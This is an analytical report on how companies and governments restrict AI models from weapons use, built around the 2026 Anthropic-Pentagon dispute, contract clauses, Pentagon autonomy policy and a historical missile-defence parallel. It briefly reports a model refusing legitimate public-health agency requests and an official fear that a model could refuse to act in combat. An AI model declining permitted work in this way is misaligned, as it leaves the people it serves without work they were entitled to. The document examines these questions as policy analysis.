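# Restrictions on Putting Early AI Systems into Weapons: Contracts, Company Policies and Enforcement

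## How an AI model reaches a weapon and who can restrict it

A restriction is any rule that keeps an AI system out of a weapon or a stated military use, whoever sets it. Companies that make AI models, drones and weapons sometimes forbid customers to use their products in weapons, usually because they consider the technology too unreliable for decisions about lethal force. Military buyers generally want to decide for themselves how to use what they buy.

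A company may want to sell a defence ministry a language model for summarising intelligence reports, but not for choosing targets. The model summarises well, but the company's own tests show mistakes that would kill the wrong people if it chose targets. After the sale, the customer runs the model, often on networks the company cannot see into, and several other firms may stand between the company and the customer. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, faced the question of what a company can still prevent, and how, in a 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the government also calls the Department of War.

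### From the developer to the unit

The developer trains the model and can retrain it, but often reaches the military through other firms. Anthropic formed a partnership in November 2024 with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, according to Open's *The Claude War*. Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through platforms run by partners like these.

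An integrator, such as Palantir, builds another company's model into a military system. It typically holds one contract with the developer and another with the government. It cannot normally retrain the model, but it writes the software around it, and so decides what data the model receives and what happens to its answers. The developer's terms apply first to the integrator, while the soldiers who use the system sign no agreement with the developer. Anthropic's platform partners agreed to the usage policy that governed military work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

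If the software will run on a drone or missile, the next company in the chain is a weapon maker. It buys from suppliers and sells to the government, and its engineers write the code that connects a model's output to the sensors, steering and warhead. Some weapon makers supply the software themselves. Anduril, an American drone company, coordinates its Altius drones with its own Lattice platform. If a maker relies entirely on its own software, no outside developer has a contract that would let it object.

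On the government's side, a programme office writes the requirements, signs the contract with the weapon maker and can pay for changes or refuse delivery. The Pentagon is changing this arrangement for autonomous systems through Project Agincourt, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created on 30 September 2026. The project gives a small central office the job of steering investment in these systems and testing a new way to buy them. Most of the money and the buying appear likely to stay with the army, navy and air force, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

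The military unit is last in the chain. It has no contract with any of the firms and can seldom rewrite the software, but it has considerable control over what the weapon does because its procedures set how much the weapon may do on its own. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call to attack or abort. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* uses this example to argue that policy determines how autonomous a weapon is as much as engineering does.

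Two courts have considered how much physical control a developer keeps over its model once it runs on a military network. The Department first argued that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, then retreated from the argument, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that a federal appeals court in Washington, hearing a parallel case, still held that Anthropic could influence the model, since it trains Claude and could in theory send updates. These findings are easier to reconcile than the courts' differing results, because Anthropic cannot alter the copy a unit is using today but does shape the next version. A restriction that has to work on the day of use must therefore already be in the model or depend on someone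 else to carry it out.

### Three uses of the same model

An AI model can do three different jobs for a military, which public debate often confuses. The first is office and planning work, such as drafting documents, searching files or arranging supplies. The second is decision support, in which the software informs or proposes and a person gives the order. For example, the software may pick likely targets out of surveillance images and rank them. In the third, the software itself selects a target and attacks it.

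Claude has reportedly been used for military decision support close to the point of attack. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. A developer may therefore be unable to establish what its model did, even after an attack.

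Just Security's example of the third use is the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as an autonomous loitering munition, a weapon that waits over an area until it finds something to strike. It can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator or a radio link. The idea is older than current AI. Israel's Harpy drone, from the early 1990s, could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters.

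A ban on the third use does not restrict the second, and Anthropic accepted this. Its usage policy for the Department prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. Such a ban may protect less than it seems to, because an officer who approves a machine's list of targets faster than anyone could check it has still formally given the order.

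### The Pentagon's definition

The US government has its own definition of an autonomous weapon system in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines it as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "a human operator". The 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" changes less than it might seem to.

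The difference between operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons matters when drafting a restriction. An operator-supervised weapon, which a person can watch and stop, still counts as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may use AI to find and track potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the munition to the target, as long as the operator chooses what to attack.

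Whether a weapon counts as autonomous then depends largely on the meaning of "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Just Security describes a less clear case, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the target group the commander selected or selecting their own targets. A supplier whose contract bans "autonomous weapons" and uses the Pentagon's definition faces the same uncertainty.

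The Directive's general standard is that designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from 2012, and the Department has never defined "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for leaving this ambiguity unresolved. The US mission to the United Nations had said in 2016 that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the setting. That argument has some merit, since a system that shoots down incoming missiles leaves a person seconds to act, while a strike on a building can wait for a second opinion. But a flexible standard gives little assurance to a supplier that wants a person to approve every attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary from before the 2023 revision,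 notes that, contrary to two common misreadings, the Directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that appeared nowhere in the Department's policy. For most autonomous weapons, the Directive requires a senior review before development and again before fielding.

The Directive binds the Department's own offices and commands, regardless of which company supplies them. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or autonomous systems that are not weapons. A language model that proposes targets to a planning staff probably falls outside it, but according to Just Security, it is unclear where software that plans and carries out several steps of an operation would belong.

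### Five kinds of restriction

A company or a government can try to restrict an AI model at several points on its path into a weapon. The methods differ mainly in how far along that path they apply.

| Restriction | What it can reach | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Internal rule: what a company lets its own staff build or sell | The company's products and deals before a sale | Copies it has already sold; later managers who repeal the rule |
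| Usage policy: the supplier's rules on what customers may do | Customers and partners who accept the terms | People further down the path who never accepted them; uses the supplier cannot see |
| Contract clause: a term that both sides sign | The signatory, with a court to enforce it | Subcontractors and end users, unless each contract passes the term on |
| Technical safeguard: trained refusals, filters, control over where the model runs | Requests to the model, whoever makes them | A purpose that the request does not reveal; a copy that the customer can alter |
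| Government rule: a law, directive or military policy | Every programme under that government, whichever firm supplies it | Software outside the rule's definitions; a government that waives or rewrites the rule |

Companies have repealed their own rules. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" use until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025, as The Intercept notes.

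The protections also weaken as a model moves toward military users. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic combines training that makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, monitoring that can sometimes intervene when a request arrives, and a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read, and it cannot interrupt the model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California therefore described the policy for defence work as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

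The appeals court disagreed, taking the view that Anthropic could enforce contractual limits through training and that the Department could reasonably fear a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The court could point to past refusals. In 2025 the commercial Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The episode involved neither a weapon nor Claude Gov, so it is weak evidence about how a military model would behave in combat. It does show the drawback of a technical safeguard, which works by declining requests and will sometimes decline legitimate ones.

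Since June 2026, federal policy has opposed safeguards that suppliers control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies, including those that work only as subcontractors, that show a repeated pattern of conduct that conflicts with its policies. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, reads the memorandum as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is less explicit, but the clause on subcontractors would let agencies act against a developer that deals only with an integrator. The memorandum also gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires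 a review every year, so the definitions above may change.

### The 2025 agreements and the dispute that followed

In July 2025 the Pentagon began dealing directly with four leading developers, when its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. The CDAO (2025) announced the agreements on 14 July and said they were meant to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps with little prompting, for warfighting, intelligence and business tasks. It also said that combatant commands and the Joint Staff could already use models through an army workspace that ran on the Ask Sage platform, and others through AI built into data platforms such as the Maven Smart System.

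The contract papers, more than 400 heavily redacted pages that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, describe work closer to joint development than to a software purchase. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to brief the Department on what their models could do, take part in simulated exercises and forecast the risks of future models. In return, they could receive benchmark data and briefings on military missions and threats. All four agreements listed "autonomous systems" as one of the areas for refining the models.

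Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told the outlet that such terms cast doubt on the limits the companies say they set. The wording leaves this unclear, since "autonomous systems" can mean unarmed vehicles as easily as armed drones, and the government has redacted its descriptions of the work that later amendments added. The agreements put the developers' engineers and policy staff in regular contact with the Department, which gives them more chance to learn how it uses their models than a supplier that works through an integrator would have. Anthropic also had unusual standing with the Department. By March 2026 Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Department's classified systems, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

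In autumn 2025 the Department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. When the company refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Such a designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from defence work. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August 2026 as unlawful retaliation for the company's views, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still open two days later, when Morse (2026) judged in *The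 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

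## Deciding what to restrict and on what grounds

During the talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. A supplier that makes such a choice also has to give a reason for it, and that reason determines when the restriction should end and which other sales the supplier should refuse.

### Unreliability

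A supplier can refuse a use because its system does not work well enough for it. That reason no longer applies once the system makes few enough mistakes, so the supplier should give the customer some idea of how few that is.

Anthropic restricted weapons use mainly on the ground of reliability. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote on 26 February that frontier AI systems, the most capable models of the day, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He meant weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. He did not object to such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable, but the Department had not accepted.

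*Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026) quotes an unnamed person close to the company, who warned that AI systems behave unpredictably in novel situations, which in a weapon could lead to "friendly fire, mission failure or unintended escalation". The same person called the refusal a product safety judgment and said Anthropic was not accusing the Pentagon of planning either use. Amodei had made a similar point in private emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote in the emails, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed, that the proposed limits reflected what Anthropic knew about its models' failure modes and were not meant to second-guess how the Department conducts operations.

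Some of Anthropic's supporters may have thought it promised more than it did. A commenter on the forum thread *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* described the weapons limit as "not wrong but early" and worried that some employees and outside signatories had missed the difference. Anthropic's conduct fits the commenter's reading. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, it reportedly pitched for a $100 million Pentagon prize for voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms.

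Banning autonomous weapons because models are unreliable also raises a problem of consistency. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is too unreliable for decision support as well. In practice, the only difference is often that a person approves the machine's proposal, and people tend to accept such proposals, a habit known as automation bias. A supplier can answer that an officer with enough time and independent information will catch mistakes that an autonomous weapon would act on. But that depends on how the military unit works, which the supplier usually cannot see. Khlaaf's objection is serious for Anthropic, which permits target analysis. It suggests that the company's ban on autonomous weapons is too narrow, not that it should be lifted.

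### Oversight and morality

Amodei gave a further reason for restriction that would remain even if the systems became more accurate. He wrote that without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgment that trained troops exercise every day, and that the necessary guardrails do not yet exist. WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026) includes remarks to CBS in which he also distinguished the models' unsolved unpredictability from the problem of a robot army that nobody oversees.

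An AI weapon can be reliable and still lack adequate oversight. If a drone force never misidentified a target but answered to only a handful of officials, unreliability would no longer be a reason to restrict it. The concern about oversight would probably be greater, because soldiers can refuse an unlawful order and a reliable machine would carry it out. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) treats a person in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike, as a protection for democracy in this sense. A supplier that restricts its model because oversight is missing should lift the restriction only when that oversight exists, however good the model becomes.

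A moral objection to machines killing people does not expire. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) raises lasting objections about law and accountability, and calls Anthropic's limits "ethical red lines", although the company's main reason for the weapons limit was technical. The organisation wants governments to agree a treaty. A group of Catholic theologians also supported Anthropic in the appeals court, filing a *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

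The view that machines should never decide to kill commits a supplier to much more than Anthropic promised. A supplier that holds it cannot offer to help make machines better at those decisions, and must keep refusing even if an autonomous weapon turns out to kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Some people would accept that because they think a person must be answerable for each death, but a supplier should know before it adopts this ground that it may have to defend refusing in such a case.

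Anthropic has given both technical and value-based grounds for its limits. It told the district court that separating Claude from them would erode the company's purpose and contradict its values. That purpose would not change if a later model passed a test, so a customer could fairly ask whether the weapons limit would end once the technical problem was solved.

### Law and reputation

Anthropic defended the surveillance limit differently. Under current law, Amodei wrote, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model can automatically assemble them into a picture of any person's life, and can do this for the whole population. Amodei argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

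This argument rests on a gap in the law and would lose much of its force if Congress closed the gap. It differs from refusing only illegal uses, a restriction that changes with the statute and the government's reading of it. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced hours after Hegseth moved against Anthropic, ties its limits on weapons and surveillance to existing laws and policies. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that this leaves the Pentagon to interpret them. Existing law is an especially weak basis for restricting autonomous weapons in the United States, since Directive 3000.09 allows them.

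Reputation and staff pressure are weaker grounds, although they can work quickly. OpenAI announced its deal on 27 February, and by 2 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted amendments that tightened the language on domestic surveillance. Tillipman attributes the change to public backlash, including a user boycott and an open letter in which hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic's position. In the letter, they accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also faced commercial pressure, as Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile downloads for the first time, according to Appfigures data cited in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026).

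Public pressure of this kind shows a supplier which uses are currently unpopular. It gives no standard for judging uses the public never hears about, and much military work is secret. It also doesn't bind the supplier once attention moves on, as when OpenAI and Google dropped their bans in 2024 and 2025.

### Parnas and the missile shield

Four decades earlier, the computer scientist David Parnas made an argument much like Anthropic's. In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon created the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, whose programme the press called "Star Wars". Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI* that in May 1985 the organisation offered him $1,000 a day to join a panel on the computing it would need. He resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter.

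*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains why nobody could trust the software for such systems. Most engineered products behave continuously, so a small change in conditions produces a small change in the result, and engineers can test some cases and infer the rest. Software moves between an enormous number of separate states, so a program that passes every test may still fail in the next situation. Programmers cope by testing under realistic conditions and repairing faults in the field.

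The programmers of a missile shield could not know the characteristics of the enemy's missiles and decoys before the battle, and an attacker might disable some of the sensors and communication links. Nobody could test the system against a realistic nuclear attack, and the war would be over before anyone could fix an error. Parnas concluded that even if the system happened to be correct, its owners could never have good reason to believe that it was.

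Parnas did not object to weapons themselves. He had spent more than eight years working on real-time software for military aircraft, and The New York Times (1985) reported that he remained a consultant to the Navy. This made it harder to dismiss him as a campaigner, but some tried. In a letter that July, John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who helped found artificial intelligence, accused scientists who called the software impossible of speaking beyond their competence to help the project's opponents (McCarthy, 1985).

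McCarthy (1985) also replied on technical grounds in *Computing for SDI*, arguing that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That may be true, but it does not answer Parnas's whole case. Even if a program were proved to meet its specification, the specification would still contain guesses about the enemy's missiles.

Parnas and Anthropic both worried about how software behaves in situations its makers did not foresee. Anthropic's claim concerned the models of "today", while Parnas thought better technology would not remove the difference between software and other engineering, and he expected little help from AI research. His objection about unreliability therefore had no obvious end date, at least for a system that nobody could rehearse. A supplier that calls a model unreliable should say whether it means errors that better training will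 reduce or conditions that no test can reproduce, because the customer can wait for an improvement only in the first case.

Parnas could resign and publish, but he had no power to stop the project. His letter and essays reached the White House staff files listed in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* (1985). The Pentagon lost one adviser when he resigned, but it can lose the product when a supplier refuses, which raises the question of whose decision it was.

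### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's argument against company restrictions appeals to democratic authority. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI use* (2026), Michael said that Congress writes the laws on surveillance, the president signs them, agencies write the regulations and the Department complies. On this view, a company that adds its own rules is making policy without having been elected to do so. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) adds that the military adopted radar, jet engines and GPS without giving companies a veto over their use. The comparison is imperfect because AI can propose targets and a jet engine can't. The point about accountability still stands, since voters can remove officials who misuse force but not a supplier's executives.

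Michael also said that American forces might have 90 seconds to destroy a hypersonic missile launched by China. In a podcast that SecurityWeek covered, he argued that a human operator might be too slow or unable to tell the targets apart, so Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would need AI. A commander in that position has no time to consult a supplier's terms. "You can’t lead tactical ops by exception," a Pentagon official told Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. The appeals court found the fear of a refusal in combat reasonable and did not require ill will from the developer, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

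The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief for the government in that case. Joel Thayer of the institute makes a narrower and more persuasive version of the argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

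It is disputed whether Anthropic ever asked to approve exceptions case by case. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. An Anthropic spokesman called the claim that Amodei wanted officials to seek permission to intercept missiles "patently false", and told Albergotti that every draft the company proposed had allowed missile defence. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies.

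A commander can plan around a rule that both sides settled before the contract began, as with the range of a missile, but a duty to telephone the supplier during an attack would give the supplier a veto. The Pentagon's argument is therefore very strong against the telephone call and considerably weaker against the fixed rule. Thayer's version also has a factual problem, because the Department's usage policy had contained both bans from the start, and the Department asked to change the terms after Claude had become embedded.

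### The suppliers' case

Suppliers can rely on the ordinary commercial principle that the military decides what it wants to buy and companies decide what they are willing to sell. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* therefore describes the quarrel as essentially a procurement disagreement. Amodei accepted that the Department was entitled to choose contractors closer to its own vision, and promised to help move its work to another provider.

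Suppliers can also justify restrictions on weapons use by arguing that they know their product best. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that the technology "fails in unpredictable ways", and that a developer's questions about military use could start a conversation about how to do the work safely. People would normally blame a maker that knew of a dangerous failure and sold the product anyway.

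Expertise is a weaker justification for the surveillance limit. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, but it has no special authority on how much surveillance a free country should accept. For that limit it can rely only on a seller's freedom to refuse, which is itself limited. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that it made little sense to treat the same product as both a security risk and essential to security.

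Suppliers also argue that they need to be able to refuse without punishment. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former senior national security officials told the appeals court in October that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes invites a supply-chain-risk designation. This argument is more about the penalty than about who decides how AI is used. One could believe that the military should have the last word on use and still think that, when a supplier refuses, it should do no more than buy elsewhere.

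### The case for statute and for independent assessment

Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, thinks both sides are relying on contracts to do what legislation should do. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they write it without public deliberation. It also gives the contractor weak protection while it runs, because under ordinary procurement rules a contractor that disagrees with the government generally has to keep performing and seek a remedy afterwards, usually money. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer questions about surveillance, lethal targeting and intelligence oversight.

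All sides invoke Congress, but they interpret its silence differently. Michael thinks the elected government may choose any use that Congress has not banned, while Amodei thinks Congress has not yet reacted to what the technology makes possible. Neither view is obviously right, which is a good reason to ask Congress to say what it wants. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) set out the issues for members in April. But legislation can also leave the military out, as the European Union's AI Act does by excluding defence entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

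Khlaaf told The Intercept that the risk forecasts AI companies have offered so far contain little evidence and favour the companies' own interests. She considers letting companies judge risks with life-or-death consequences a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes". The Pentagon also calls supplier control undemocratic, but Khlaaf wants independent assessors to examine the systems, which could easily lead to stricter limits than Anthropic's. Her proposal would be a good way to check whether a model works, but it would do less about surveillance, where the problem is a model that works perfectly.

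### If the supplier is wrong

A supplier that is too cautious could withhold a model that would have saved lives. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) reports that AI-enabled detection and strike systems in Ukraine engage targets at three to four times the usual rate, with fewer casualties. Those figures cover battlefield systems in general, so they do not measure what the military loses without Claude, but they suggest that a mistaken refusal could do serious harm.

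The effect of a supplier's refusal depends on whether the military can replace its model. A refusal mattered a great deal when Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the classified networks. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that a state should keep its own rules, logs and final approvals in software it owns, and treat every commercial model as a replaceable part. The paper does not test this design experimentally, and swapping models would take more work than its diagrams suggest. Still, the design could let the government keep its authority without taking away a supplier's right to refuse.

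The Pentagon's statements suggest that the restrictions do little immediate harm. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Amodei said that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's use of Claude. Michael's missile example suggests the Department expects to need more autonomy later. If so, a supplier's error would do more harm as the models improved.

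A supplier can also be too permissive. If a company approves its model for target analysis and the model is not good enough, the harm falls on people who had no part in the sale. A statute or an independent test could catch this mistake, while the Pentagon's preferred arrangement relies on the military to catch it.

### If the government is wrong

Officials could misread the law, or order something lawful but terrible. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government acts first on its own interpretation of the law. Tillipman notes that a contractor's dispute might take months or years to resolve, by which time the surveillance or strike has happened. This risk is the strongest argument against leaving the decision entirely to the military, and Parnell's assurances do not remove it, because a later official could change the policy.

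A supplier's ban may not prevent misuse, since Anthropic has no technical way to enforce its own on Claude Gov. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude in service if Anthropic had ordered the military to stop using it. A company's refusal probably has most of its effect earlier, by keeping a product out of a contract or by making a disagreement public. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed Americans that their government can lawfully buy records of their movements, and that the Pentagon did not want suppliers to limit the analysis of those records.

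A statute is more likely to protect people outside the contract, because a court can enforce it against the government whichever company supplied the model. It does less for foreign civilians, who seldom have access to American courts. This is part of the appeal of the treaty Human Rights Watch wants.

### If rival suppliers differ

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns. By then, xAI had already agreed to do classified work, according to the official who spoke to Albergotti. OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed that in their Pentagon work they would drop the guardrails that apply to ordinary users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). By September, Michael confirmed that 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had left Anthropic,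 Constantin reports, so the company's refusal had mostly moved the work to its competitors.

When a company refuses to supply a model for a weapon because the model is unreliable, a rival may supply one instead. If the rival's model is more reliable, both companies may be right, because reliability varies between models. If it is just as unreliable, the refusal has not reduced the danger. A company that objects on moral grounds has a reason to refuse even if a rival steps in, because it does not want to take part in killing, but it cannot then claim that its refusal prevented any deaths.

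Just Security argues that if a competitor undercut Anthropic, all AI companies' safety commitments would lose credibility. But competitors have a commercial incentive to do so. Tillipman reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff he expected at least one other developer, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". A law that binds the Department would remove that incentive, because the Pentagon could not obtain a forbidden use from any supplier.

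## Writing the restriction

A supplier should word its restriction so that a contracting officer, a soldier and perhaps a judge would all understand it in the same way. OpenAI and Google both say they rule out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), and Anthropic refused the same two uses. But the companies' terms differ much more than their statements do, and one company's wording would probably forbid a drone attack that another's would allow.

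### The wordings and what remains secret

The public has only fragments of each company's terms. The best source for Anthropic's terms is its lawsuit. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in March 2026, records that the company would accept "all lawful uses" of Claude with "two critical exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Those words come from a declaration Anthropic filed in court, not from a contract. The declaration also describes the usage policy for defence work as "broad restrictions that would have prohibited" both uses, so the policy's wording may have been different and broader.

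Amodei's public statement refers to "fully autonomous weapons" instead. The word "fully" could exempt any weapon with even slight human involvement. "Lethal autonomous warfare" avoids that problem, but "lethal" might exempt a system that shoots down missiles or destroys an unmanned radar station. Anthropic may have wanted to exempt missile defence, since it said every draft it proposed had allowed it. Without a definition, a military lawyer would have to guess which systems the restriction covers.

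Amodei and Michael traded draft clauses by email between December 2025 and March 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes the exchange but does not reproduce the drafts. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, reconstructs part of the talks from public and private sources and warns that the private ones might be wrong. By this account, the Department offered to affirm that it would ensure "appropriate human oversight" and "retain the ability to override or disable the AI system", followed by "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw a loophole in the last two words. If the Department decided that an override was inappropriate, perhaps because an enemy might seize it, the promise would not apply.

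According to thezvi, the Department later agreed to drop most uses of the phrase, and the two sides had probably found acceptable wording on autonomous weapons before they fell out over the analysis of bulk data about Americans. Michael's 4 March email telling Amodei "we are very close here" fits this account, although Hegseth had already signed the supply-chain-risk designation by then.

OpenAI has published more of its contract wording than either rival, but it chose which parts to release. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out one paragraph on weapons and one on intelligence work, both from 28 February, and two sentences on surveillance that the company added on 2 March. Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national-security partnerships, told a questioner on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you," according to The Intercept's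 *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clear up the doubts only by releasing the contract.

Google signed its classified agreement in April 2026. The company confirmed that the terms permit "any lawful government purpose", The Next Web reported. The full details are classified, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* attributes the account of Google's limits to an anonymous source cited by the technology news outlet The Information. In the version that The Jerusalem Post carried, the parties agree that without "appropriate human oversight and control", the system is "not intended for" either domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons and "should not" serve those purposes. The wording expressly includes target selection. The Decoder also quotes a sentence stating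 that the agreement gives Google no right "to control or veto" lawful government operations.

Contract drafters normally write "shall" or "will" when they mean a duty. "Not intended for" describes a purpose, and "should not" reads as advice. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised Google's agreement for its "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", Axios reports. Google's wording improves on OpenAI's by naming target selection and calling for control as well as oversight. But the agreement also requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, so the company could not easily use a filter to enforce the advisory clause.

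### OpenAI's weapons clause, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's public red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract clause is longer and weaker.

It begins by allowing the Department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", the phrase that Hegseth had ordered into the Department's AI contracts in January, as long as the use is consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that these conditions add almost nothing. Applicable law repeats "lawful", the Department sets its own operational requirements, and in their view no established protocols exist yet. They may go too far on the last point, because the Directive's testing rules are a protocol of a kind, though the Department writes those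 too.

Under the ban, the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", and most of these words are open to argument. A model probably acts "independently" when no person gives or approves the order. If so, the ban would not cover forty proposed strikes that an officer approved in a minute without checking any of them. "Direct" could mean choosing the target, steering the drone or merely sending it commands. If a model ranks targets and a separate program launches a drone at the top one, OpenAI could argue that its model directed the attack, and the Department could argue that the launch program did.

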